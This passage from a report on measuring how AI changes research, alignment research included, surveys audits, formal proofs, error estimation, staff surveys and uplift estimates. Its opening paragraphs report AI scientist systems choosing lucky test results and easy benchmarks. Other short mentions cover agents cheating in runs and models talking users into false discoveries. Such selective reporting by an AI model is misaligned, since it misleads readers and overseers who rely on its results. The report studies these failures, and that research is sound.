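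A second test examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. Each system chose among five candidates, and Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose this candidate in 49% of trials with the reversed scores and in none with the original scores. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10% of trials with the reversed scores and 1% with the original scores. Readers of the resulting paper would see only the chosen experiment, whose test score is partly due to luck.

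The systems also chose their benchmarks badly. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on a list of 20 in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever those datasets were. When The AI Scientist v2 had access to earlier methods' scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18% when it didn't.

All of these flaws came from the AI systems, since nobody else made the choices. But no human researchers did the same task, so the study can't show that AI makes such mistakes more often than people, who also report their best results and pick convenient benchmarks. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are now out of date.

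The study's findings about detection are more likely to last. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether projects contained each flaw, using sets in which half the projects had it. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. An audit that reads only papers could miss most flaws of this kind.

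Even with the logs and code, the model caught only 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 in 100 projects were flawed, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones. A person would then have to check all 35 or so flagged projects, more than three quarters of which would be sound.

### AI answers to open mathematical problems

Theoretical work has no test data, so an audit has to rely on expert graders or machine-checked proofs. Google DeepMind's December 2025 run of Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems produced an unusually complete set of grades. Aletheia's built-in verifier first passed 212 answers. Mathematicians who mostly didn't specialize in the relevant areas quickly filtered these, and specialists then examined the most promising.

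The team could not clearly grade 12 of the answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports these results for the other 200.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not what Erdős was asking, and often trivial | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

The shares apply only to answers that had already passed Aletheia's own verifier. The 13 meaningful answers cover 1.9% of all 700 problems. Both figures could be slightly low, because the first graders prioritized speed and may have rejected some correct answers.

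Some of the "meaningful" results also weren't new. For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution. For three more, it produced its own solution, and the team later found an earlier one. One of those was close to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The other five results appeared to be new. Two solved a whole problem, and three solved part of one. The team had earlier counted nine new results, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), from November, counts four. The team considered none of the five important enough for a research paper of its own.

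Checking the literature and the intended meaning took the team longer than checking the proofs. An audit that graded only correctness would have counted 63 successes instead of the 13 that answered the real question.

The wrong proofs were clearly the AI's errors, but it is less clear who was responsible for the 50 misdirected answers. Aletheia often chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term, but nobody had given it the definitions used on the website that lists the problems. In other cases, the problem was stated wrongly on the website or by Erdős himself. Aletheia's answer to problem 75 was misdirected because Erdős had made a mistake when he wrote the problem down in one paper. Aletheia correctly solved the problem exactly as written there, and that version was fairly hard.

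These rates are out of date. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released results from an unreleased model on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that all ten came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so readers don't have to wonder whether two thirds of the proofs are wrong.

*FrontierMath Erdős* is a much harder test, made from Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. This isn't comparable with Aletheia's 6.5%, because Aletheia's successes were among the easiest problems on the site, which *FrontierMath Erdős* deliberately leaves out.

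### What a machine-checked proof settles

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, barring a rare bug in the checker. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how convincing it sounds. Lean therefore catches nearly all invalid steps, even in long proofs.

Lean would reject any proof of the earlier false lemma about two monitors. The model could then add the assumption that the monitors' mistakes are independent, and Lean would accept the new version even if the real monitors tend to miss the same actions. The model would at least have to write the assumption down, where a reader could question it.

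A proof can also be correct but establish a different claim from the one the researchers intended. Suppose a team wants to prove that an overseer can always shut a system down. They describe the system in Lean as a set of states, make an "off" command available in each, and prove that the command always leads to a stopped state. The theorem is true, but the description omits the possibility that the system persuades the overseer never to give the command.

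*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. It presents the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, with provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes. The proof can establish that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that a real AI system's preferences satisfy them, or that the outcomes labelled catastrophic in the Lean file include the ones we should worry about.

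Theorems about debates between two AI systems before a human judge raise the same problem, whether or not a computer has checked their proofs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol with guarantees for problems that are "sufficiently stable". Anyone using it on a safety assessment first has to show that the assessment meets this condition. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing protocols assume a person can judge each small sub-question clearly and correctly. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, experts will still disagree on some of the sub-questions.

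With a formal proof, reviewers therefore need to check the statement rather than the steps. This can save a lot of time, since a page of definitions is quicker to read than fifty pages of argument. But deciding whether the definitions match the real claim is conceptual research, and a system can easily satisfy the literal wording of a problem while missing its point, as Aletheia did in 50 of its answers. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification also can't establish whether a result is new. And because mathematicians have formalised only a small part of their literature, a system that works in Lean has fewer known results to build on.

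None of these audits sampled alignment theory, so they give no estimate of how often AI-assisted arguments in that field are wrong. Counting corrected and withdrawn papers would be a poor substitute, because it would miss errors that nobody noticed.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Even a careful audit misses some errors. There are two simple ways to estimate how many.

The first needs two reviewers who check the same work separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, there are about 20. In general,

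total errors ≈ (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20.

One reviewer found 12 errors and the other found 10, with 6 in common, so together they found 16 different errors. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which leaves about 4 still to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With counts this small, the true total could be anywhere from 16 to about 25 through chance alone.

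The formula assumes that the reviewers catch errors independently and that every error is equally easy to find. The estimate leaves out any errors that neither reviewer can detect. It is also too low if errors vary in difficulty, because both reviewers tend to find the same easy ones. The last row of the table assumes 10 easy errors, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 30 hard ones, each with a 10% chance.

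| Errors in the work | True total | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all equally easy to find | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| The same 20, plus 10 that neither reviewer can see | 30 | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 easy and 30 hard | 40 | 17 | 2 | 24 |

Copies of one AI model are particularly unsuitable as the two reviewers because they are likely to miss the same errors. If both find the same 12 errors, the formula gives a total of (12 × 12) ÷ 12 = 12, which suggests that none remain. The formula gives too high a total if one reviewer checks mostly the mathematics and the other mostly the code, because they will find few errors in common.

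The second method estimates how many errors reviewers miss by planting some on purpose, called seeded errors. Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70%, and also find 21 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there are about 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 real errors, and they missed about 9. With only 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is uncertain, so the true number of real errors could plausibly be from 25 to 44.

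For example, Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60% of the planted errors, and the team confirmed 263 real mistakes in 60 papers. The papers therefore contained about 263 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 438 mistakes of the kinds the checker looked for, about 175 of which it missed. That is about seven mistakes per paper. The average for all papers is probably lower, because the team had chosen papers with at least one flagged substantive mistake.

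This estimate is too low if the seeded errors are easier to find than real ones. In the example with 20 seeds, if reviewers catch only 35% of real errors, the 21 they found imply a total of 60, and 39 remain instead of 9. Seeds probably are too easy, partly because people can only plant mistakes they think of, which leaves out alien ones. A planted error also tends to contradict the rest of a sound paper, whereas a mistaken assumption made at the start may be consistent with everything built on it.

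Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that would produce harder seeds, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. If these errors are harder to find than accidental ones, the resulting estimate will be too high. Using both easy and hard seeds would give a range, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

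These biases matter most when researchers compare work done with and without AI. Suppose a paper written without AI contains 20 errors, all of which the reviewers could in principle find. A similar paper written with AI contains 24, but neither reviewer is able to detect 10 of them. On average, the two-reviewer method will estimate 20 errors in the first paper and 14 in the second. The AI-assisted paper will appear to have 30% fewer errors when it has 20% more. Using reviewers with different training, such as a human specialist and models from two developers, would make this less likely. The estimate would still leave out any error that none of them can detect, and such an error might come to light only when someone tries to use the result.

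## Surveys, usage data and output counts

Many organisations count what their staff produce with AI or ask them whether it helps, but few run trials or audits of their own research. Counts and survey answers are easy to collect and cover real work with the newest models. However, most come from the companies that make the models. These figures mainly measure how much people do, so they are better evidence about speed than about quality or undetected errors.

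### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic surveys its staff partly because it has to estimate in its risk reports how close its models are to automating research. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of over three. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the numbers were inflated. If accurate, they would mean that even the most aggressive forecasts had underestimated progress.

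An average of individual speed-ups can also mislead, even when every survey answer is accurate. Suppose two people each have a ten-hour task, and AI makes one of them five times as fast but doesn't help the other. The average speed-up is three times, but their total time falls only from 20 hours to 12, a speed-up of 1.67 times.

In May 2026, METR criticised how Anthropic used a later survey in its February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no".

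Suppose a company asks 16 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all of them say no. Even if the company picked them at random, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree (at 95% confidence). If one of the 16 didn't answer, that limit only rises to 18%, but the missing person may be the one who has seen the model do a junior researcher's job. A yes-or-no question about replacement also can't detect a model that doubles the speed of research without replacing anyone. METR similarly found that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

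METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey itself. Outsiders are therefore in a worse position than METR to judge.

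By October 2026 the self-reports were much higher. Anthropic staff who voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the factor of 12. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, though by far too little to explain a factor that large. Enthusiasts may also be more likely to vote, and voters may think of the tasks on which AI helped most. They would probably never have attempted many of those tasks by hand, and for such tasks uplift overstates the gain in value.

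### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published figures on its agents' performance as well as its researchers' impressions. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, without human help, agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

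How much time this saves depends on how long it takes to give instructions and check the result. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and it takes 45 minutes to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The expected time in hours is then

0.75 + (1 − success rate) × 3.

| Agent's success rate | Expected time per task | Change from working by hand |
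|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3 h 4 min | 2% longer |
| 25% | 3 h | None |
| 46% | 2 h 22 min | 21% shorter |
| 79% | 1 h 23 min | 54% shorter |

With these invented times, the improvement between March and October turns delegation from a slight waste of time into a useful saving. The table's figures hold only if the researcher recognises every failure. If one failure in five gets through the check, about 19% of the work the researcher accepts is wrong at a 46% success rate, and about 5% at 79%. We therefore can't infer much about escaped errors from a completion rate unless we also know how good the checking is.

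Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they learn what agents do well, the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. The rate can also stay flat while agents improve a lot, if researchers give them harder work as they get better. Testing each model on the same set of tasks would avoid both problems.

OpenAI's other measures include spending on agents, researchers' opinions, lines of code changed, the number of experiments, and an index of benchmark scores. None of these measures tracks mistakes. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with the activity metrics. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

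### Eight times the code

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was producing. If coding used to take a share α of a researcher's time, and code output rises by a factor M while everything else stays the same, the Cobb-Douglas rule gives

uplift = M^α.

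Kwa assumes that coding took half the time, so eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. If coding took only a quarter of the time, the uplift would be 1.7.

The rule assumes a moderate bottleneck, in which extra code is worth less and less without more thinking. Kwa also considered much tighter bottlenecks and found that they barely change the estimated uplift. In one version of the model, AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast to explain the rise in output. Researchers would then write eight times as much code in 17% of their day instead of half of it, leaving about 66% more time for everything else. The uplift comes to 2.7, almost the same as before.

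If each line of code needed a fixed amount of thinking to be useful, researchers who had spent half their time thinking and half coding could at most double their useful code, even if AI wrote it instantly and they spent all their time thinking. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either thinking is not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code is useless.

That possibility is the main weakness of the estimate. METR's 2025 trial suggested that AI-assisted developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code for similar tasks, though with wide uncertainty. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 to correct for this lowers the estimated uplift to about 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the real increase in useful code might be only 2.5 times, which would give an uplift of 1.6. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research,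 but some may write more code just because it has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with it, and it is higher than some slightly earlier estimates by outsiders. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, estimates the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the time of writing.

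Computing power is a second bottleneck at the level of the company. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and writing experiments faster doesn't provide more of it. One formula that Kwa cites gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing an exponent of 0.45. With the same amount of computing, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up the company's research by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. To double the company's pace, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive.

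### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, rather than the inputs. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. They didn't ask to test those models themselves. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

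METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and its team wasn't unanimous.

The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results of analysing the index in several ways.

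| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range over other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa notes, it doesn't cover the choice of which models to include, and most alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects what the public data can establish.

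The comparison also depends on the starting point. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The figure is lower when all developers are included, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. However, unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

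METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause.

AI's effect is smaller than the overall speedup if other factors also contributed. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2). This figure is the closest to a causal effect of AI, but it relies on a subjective estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

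Readers can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This claim is important for judging how much more AI could help, but little public evidence supports it.

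Outside access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but added that it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

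### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Staff said they were 12 times as fast while the models were improving at about twice the old rate. The two figures may be consistent. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who didn't work on the assessment, connects them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes perhaps two to three times as much progress on algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times.

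Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. This adjustment brings the estimate to about ten times, close to what the staff reported.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the formula that Kwa cites, the same doubling needs an uplift of only 3.5. The factor of ten comes mainly from extra assumptions about training compute and diminishing returns, and Cotra says that substantially more or less is plausible. The benchmark trend would not show whether staff are right about their own speed or are overestimating it by a factor of three.

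| Evidence | What it estimates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Felt productivity | 2 times (median) |
| Kwa, from code output in mid-2026 | A researcher's total output | About 2.5 times |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Felt speed at one's own work | About 12 times |
| Cotra, from METR's assessment | Labour needed to double progress | About 10 times |
| METR, October 2026 | Progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes | About 2 times |

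### Does any of this apply to safety research?

METR measured how quickly models gained capabilities. A company could double that pace without doing more safety research, or while doing worse safety research, so METR's assessment is at most indirect evidence about alignment research.

Some of the effect probably carries over to alignment research. Alignment researchers at Anthropic use the same agents and write much the same kind of code. One of METR's interviewees said that people now try far more ideas because each no longer takes a day or two to implement. This should help an alignment team that trains small models as much as it helps a capabilities team.

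By Kwa's formula, the benefit would vary widely between researchers. Someone who used to spend 80% of their time writing code for experiments would gain a factor of 5.3 from producing eight times as much code, while a theorist who spent 10% of their time on code would gain a factor of 1.2. These figures hold only if the quality of the work stays the same. They exclude any help with thinking, which could be substantial but which no output count measures.

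If AI made capabilities research twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, safety researchers could all truthfully report a large benefit while safety research fell further behind capabilities research. Whether safety research keeps up also depends on how a company divides its resources. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of compute allocation and of how well people oversee the company's agents. These measures are more relevant to safety than lines of code, and an outside check would make them more credible.

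### Scientists outside the AI companies

Surveys of scientists in general show a similar shift in bottlenecks. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. Nearly half used AI every day. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast, a much smaller effect than Anthropic's staff report.

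About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Asking about the backlog is useful because people can observe it directly, without imagining how long their work would have taken without AI. But a growing backlog could mean that AI suggests many good ideas or many bad ones.

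*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., Science, 2025) measured output using more than two million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN up to mid-2024. It compared authors whose abstracts began to look AI-written with similar authors whose abstracts didn't. The apparent AI users posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on the other two. Some of the difference may be a selection effect, as with the early adopters in Anthropic's study of social scientists.

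The finding about quality matters more for alignment. More complex writing went with a higher chance of journal publication among papers that people had apparently written themselves, but with a lower chance among papers with signs of AI writing. Before language models, a reader short of time could treat careful prose as weak evidence of careful thought, because both took effort. AI has made careful prose much easier to produce. This affects readers of conceptual work most, since they have no experiment to rerun and may have relied more on how well an argument was written.

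Publication is an imperfect measure of quality. The papers also predate current models, which write better and can do more of the research, so the relationship may have changed again.

### Estimating how much text AI wrote

To study AI's effect on a whole literature, researchers need to know how much of the text came from AI. Detectors for single documents make mistakes, but estimating a share for thousands of documents is easier. Language models use some words more often than people do. If people use a word at rate h, models use it at rate m, and AI wrote a share α of the text, the word's overall rate is

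f = (1 − α)h + αm, so α = (f − h) ÷ (m − h).

For example, suppose a word appears in 2 of every 10,000 abstracts written before language models, and in 42 of every 10,000 that a model has rewritten. If it now appears in 10 of every 10,000, the estimated share of rewritten abstracts is (10 − 2) ÷ (42 − 2) = 20%. In practice, researchers use many words and choose the α that makes the observed text most likely. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% in mathematics papers.

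The estimate depends on the accuracy of both rates. If people have picked up the word from AI text and now use it 6 times in 10,000 on their own, the true share in the example is 11%. If newer models use it only 22 times in 10,000, the share is 40%. Authors may also delete words that have become known as signs of AI. The rates for people come from old papers and those for AI come from particular models, so the method gets less reliable over time.

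It also can't identify which papers used AI. Nor can it distinguish a paper in which a model fixed the grammar from one in which the model supplied the argument, which is the more important distinction for a study of alignment research.

Disclosure statements don't reliably identify which papers involved AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, examined about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, explicitly disclosed AI use. If 20% of authors use AI and 0.1% disclose it, comparing papers with and without a disclosure is almost useless, because nearly one in five papers without a disclosure would involve AI, and the few authors who disclosed it would probably be unusual in other ways.

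### What alignment forums see

Much conceptual alignment research appears on forums, where moderators see AI-assisted work first. In March 2025, LessWrong told people who used AI for writing to spend at least one minute per 50 words on reading and editing, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post, and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. The policy's time minimum is a rough attempt to restore the effort that polished prose used to require, though moderators can't observe how long anyone spent.

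That year the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote that ten to twenty new users a day were submitting posts about having discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to a language model. The posts generally looked AI-written. Two essays on the site responded to such posts. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* addressed people who believed they had found a conscious AI or made a breakthrough with one. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* advised readers to ask a model for a critical analysis of their work in a fresh conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. This makes sense because a model assesses a theory poorly after weeks of encouraging the person who proposed it.

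These reports show that AI can persuade people that they have made discoveries when they haven't, and that the burden falls partly on whoever has to read the results. They are poor evidence about professional alignment researchers. The moderators' counts cover mostly new users, and a count of rejected posts leaves out the good work that AI made possible and the bad work that the moderators accepted. The number of submissions also depends on how many people use chatbots and have heard of the forum.

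No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers as a group how AI affects their work. Anthropic's polls presumably include some of them, but the published average also includes people who build more capable models. It could include both a theorist who saw no benefit and an engineer who felt they worked 20 times as fast.

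## How the alignment field could keep track

Nobody yet measures from year to year how AI is changing alignment research. Researchers have proposed experiments that would answer parts of the question, and several trial designs don't require people to give up AI for long. The field has only a few hundred researchers, so one modest programme could track most of its output, though many of its estimates would be rough.

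### Experiments on problems with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents and people on fuzzy tasks whose answers the testers already know. These could be tasks that only experts can judge, or research problems that someone solved after the date when the model's training data end.

In one experiment, an agent gets the log of a completed project (its notes, drafts and code) up to, say, week four of sixteen, and has to continue the work. The fairest human comparison would be with researchers who read the same log but never worked on the project, since the original team knew things that nobody wrote down. Scoring is difficult because the project took only one path, and another might have been just as good. Judges who know how the project ended could rate each proposed next step without knowing who proposed it. Testers should also include abandoned projects, because if every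 log comes from a success, an agent that never recommends stopping will look better than it is.

Problems solved after the cutoff are scarce. If the field solves 40 suitable problems a year and a model's training data end six months before its release, testers start with about 20, and they can't use those on a newer model that has trained on the answers. For some experiments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which would provide more problems but less information about current systems. Testers also count a problem as solved only when experts accept an answer, so if the experts are confidently wrong, testers will mark the correct answer as a mistake.

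Bowkis and colleagues would also have non-experts solve such problems with help from agents, while varying how the team is structured and how it reviews work. This imitates a future in which nobody involved can judge the AI's answer directly. However, the agents may have been trained on the approval of experts in that subject. They could be more reliable there than on questions that no human understands, so a good result would be weak evidence about those questions, while a bad result would be more informative.

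Comparing team structures takes many teams. Suppose 64 teams vary in three ways: whether a person or an agent picks the direction, whether one or two people review the work, and whether reviewers see the logs. Each choice divides the teams into two groups of 32. If about half of the teams reach the right answer, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 35 percentage points and would probably miss much smaller differences.

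Planted errors can test whether people discount correlated evidence enough, which no audit of single papers can do, as well as what share of errors reviewers catch. In the exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose, the team hiding errors could give ten papers the same false assumption and ask the other team to estimate the overall risk.

An easier way to test the same skill is to have agents predict sets of related events. If each of five events has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 33% if they are independent and 80% if they always occur together. An agent that is well calibrated on single events but bad at estimating these joint probabilities shouldn't compile safety assessments. But an agent that does well on elections or prices might not do as well with evidence about scheming.

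The proposal to test whether safety researchers notice faulty AI outputs also seems worth repairing. One necessary change is to include sound research, because people who suspect a trick will flag everything. A reviewer who flags nine of ten faulty papers and seven of ten sound ones is hardly distinguishing between them, while one who flags seven of the faulty papers and one of the sound ones is doing fairly well.

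Arcadia Impact, which studied its own agents' runs, plans to release its software and has asked other groups to contribute logs. It wants to learn how failures depend on the task, the metric and the researcher's input. A shared collection would be much more informative than three case studies, but groups may hold back embarrassing runs. Suppose agents cheat in 30% of runs, and groups share half of their clean runs but only a fifth of the runs with cheating. Cheating would then appear in about 15% of the shared logs. If groups registered every run before it started, readers could at least count the missing ones.

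### Trials that let people keep using AI

METR is considering shorter and more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, because a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Many people who would refuse a month without AI might accept an afternoon. Paying 60 alignment researchers $200 an hour for a four-hour session would cost $48,000. If everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back the tasks that AI helps with most. The trial would estimate AI's uplift on that task, or the difference between two models if everyone had AI. Its main weakness is that four hours is too short to choose a project or discover that the project's central assumption is wrong.

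Companies could also randomise when people get a new model. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased roll-outs an underused opportunity that takes little extra effort, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once anyway. Suppose a lottery gives a model to 100 of a company's 200 researchers on 1 March and to the rest six weeks later. The difference between the groups in those six weeks estimates the effect of having the new model instead of the old one, and nobody loses a tool they already had.

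The main weakness of timed access is the short window, which suits coding and experiments better than conceptual research. People with access will also share results and code with colleagues who don't have it yet. Randomizing access by team reduces this problem, but 20 teams of ten provide less information than 200 people randomized individually. If a company gives the model to its keenest users first, the comparison is subject to selection bias, because those users may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect the results.

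Random encouragement leaves the decision about AI to the researcher. Everyone may use it, but a randomly chosen half get a reason to use it more, such as training or free credit. The effect of AI use is then

(average result with encouragement − average result without) ÷ (share using AI with encouragement − share without).

For example, suppose 70% of the encouraged researchers use agents, compared with 50% of the others, and judges give the two groups' work average scores of 3.1 and 3.0. The estimated effect of using agents is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 points. This estimate applies only to the 20% of researchers who used agents because of the encouragement. It would be biased if encouragement also affected the work in other ways, such as if the training taught people to check their sources more carefully.

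The bigger weakness is that the trial needs many participants. If encouragement changes the behaviour of only one person in five, it needs 25 times as many as a trial in which everybody complies. Once nearly all researchers use AI, encouraging them to do some work without it would make more sense, for example by paying a random half to draft an argument themselves before they consult a model. This might be the most practical design for conceptual research, since it takes days instead of months and anyone can decline.

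Organisations could also randomise review instead of AI use, by choosing half of their finished papers by lottery for an extra, more thorough review before publication. Comparing how the two groups of papers hold up later would estimate how much the extra review helps, and the errors it catches would be a sample of those that ordinary review misses. This design can't show whether AI caused the errors, because authors still choose how much AI to use, but it would help research managers decide where to spend limited reviewing time.

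### An illustrative programme

Suppose a field has 300 researchers who finish 400 works a year, including papers, long posts and internal reports. All numbers in this programme are illustrative.

| Part of the programme | Amount each year | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and a short record | 400 works, two hours each | 100 |
| Audit | 80 works, two reviewers for two days each | 320 |
| Planted errors | 60 errors in copies of 30 works, one day to plant and one to review | 60 |
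| Later scoring | 80 works after one year and 80 after two, two reviewers for half a day each | 160 |

The total is 640 person-days, or about three full-time people. That is roughly 1% of the field's working time.

Researchers would register a project when they start it, so that abandoned projects also count. A short record would name the models, the parts of the work they contributed to, who chose the main metric or argument, and the assumptions the conclusion depends on. Software would log the agents' runs, and each organisation would keep its own full logs.

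A lottery would pick a fifth of the finished works for audit. The two reviewers would come from other organisations and work separately. They would first judge the work without knowing whether AI was involved, then open the logs and judge it again. The blinded verdict allows a fair comparison between work done with and without AI, while the logs help reviewers find errors that aren't visible in the text and trace where they came from.

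New reviewers would score 80 works after one year and again after two. Half would come from the audited works and half from the rest, so if the audit happens before publication, comparing the two groups would test the effect of extra review. The reviewers would know about later experiments and criticism, but not the earlier scores. Work that first looked better than it was should now score lower. Rescoring matters most for conceptual research, where someone may later find a counterexample that no earlier reviewer thought of.

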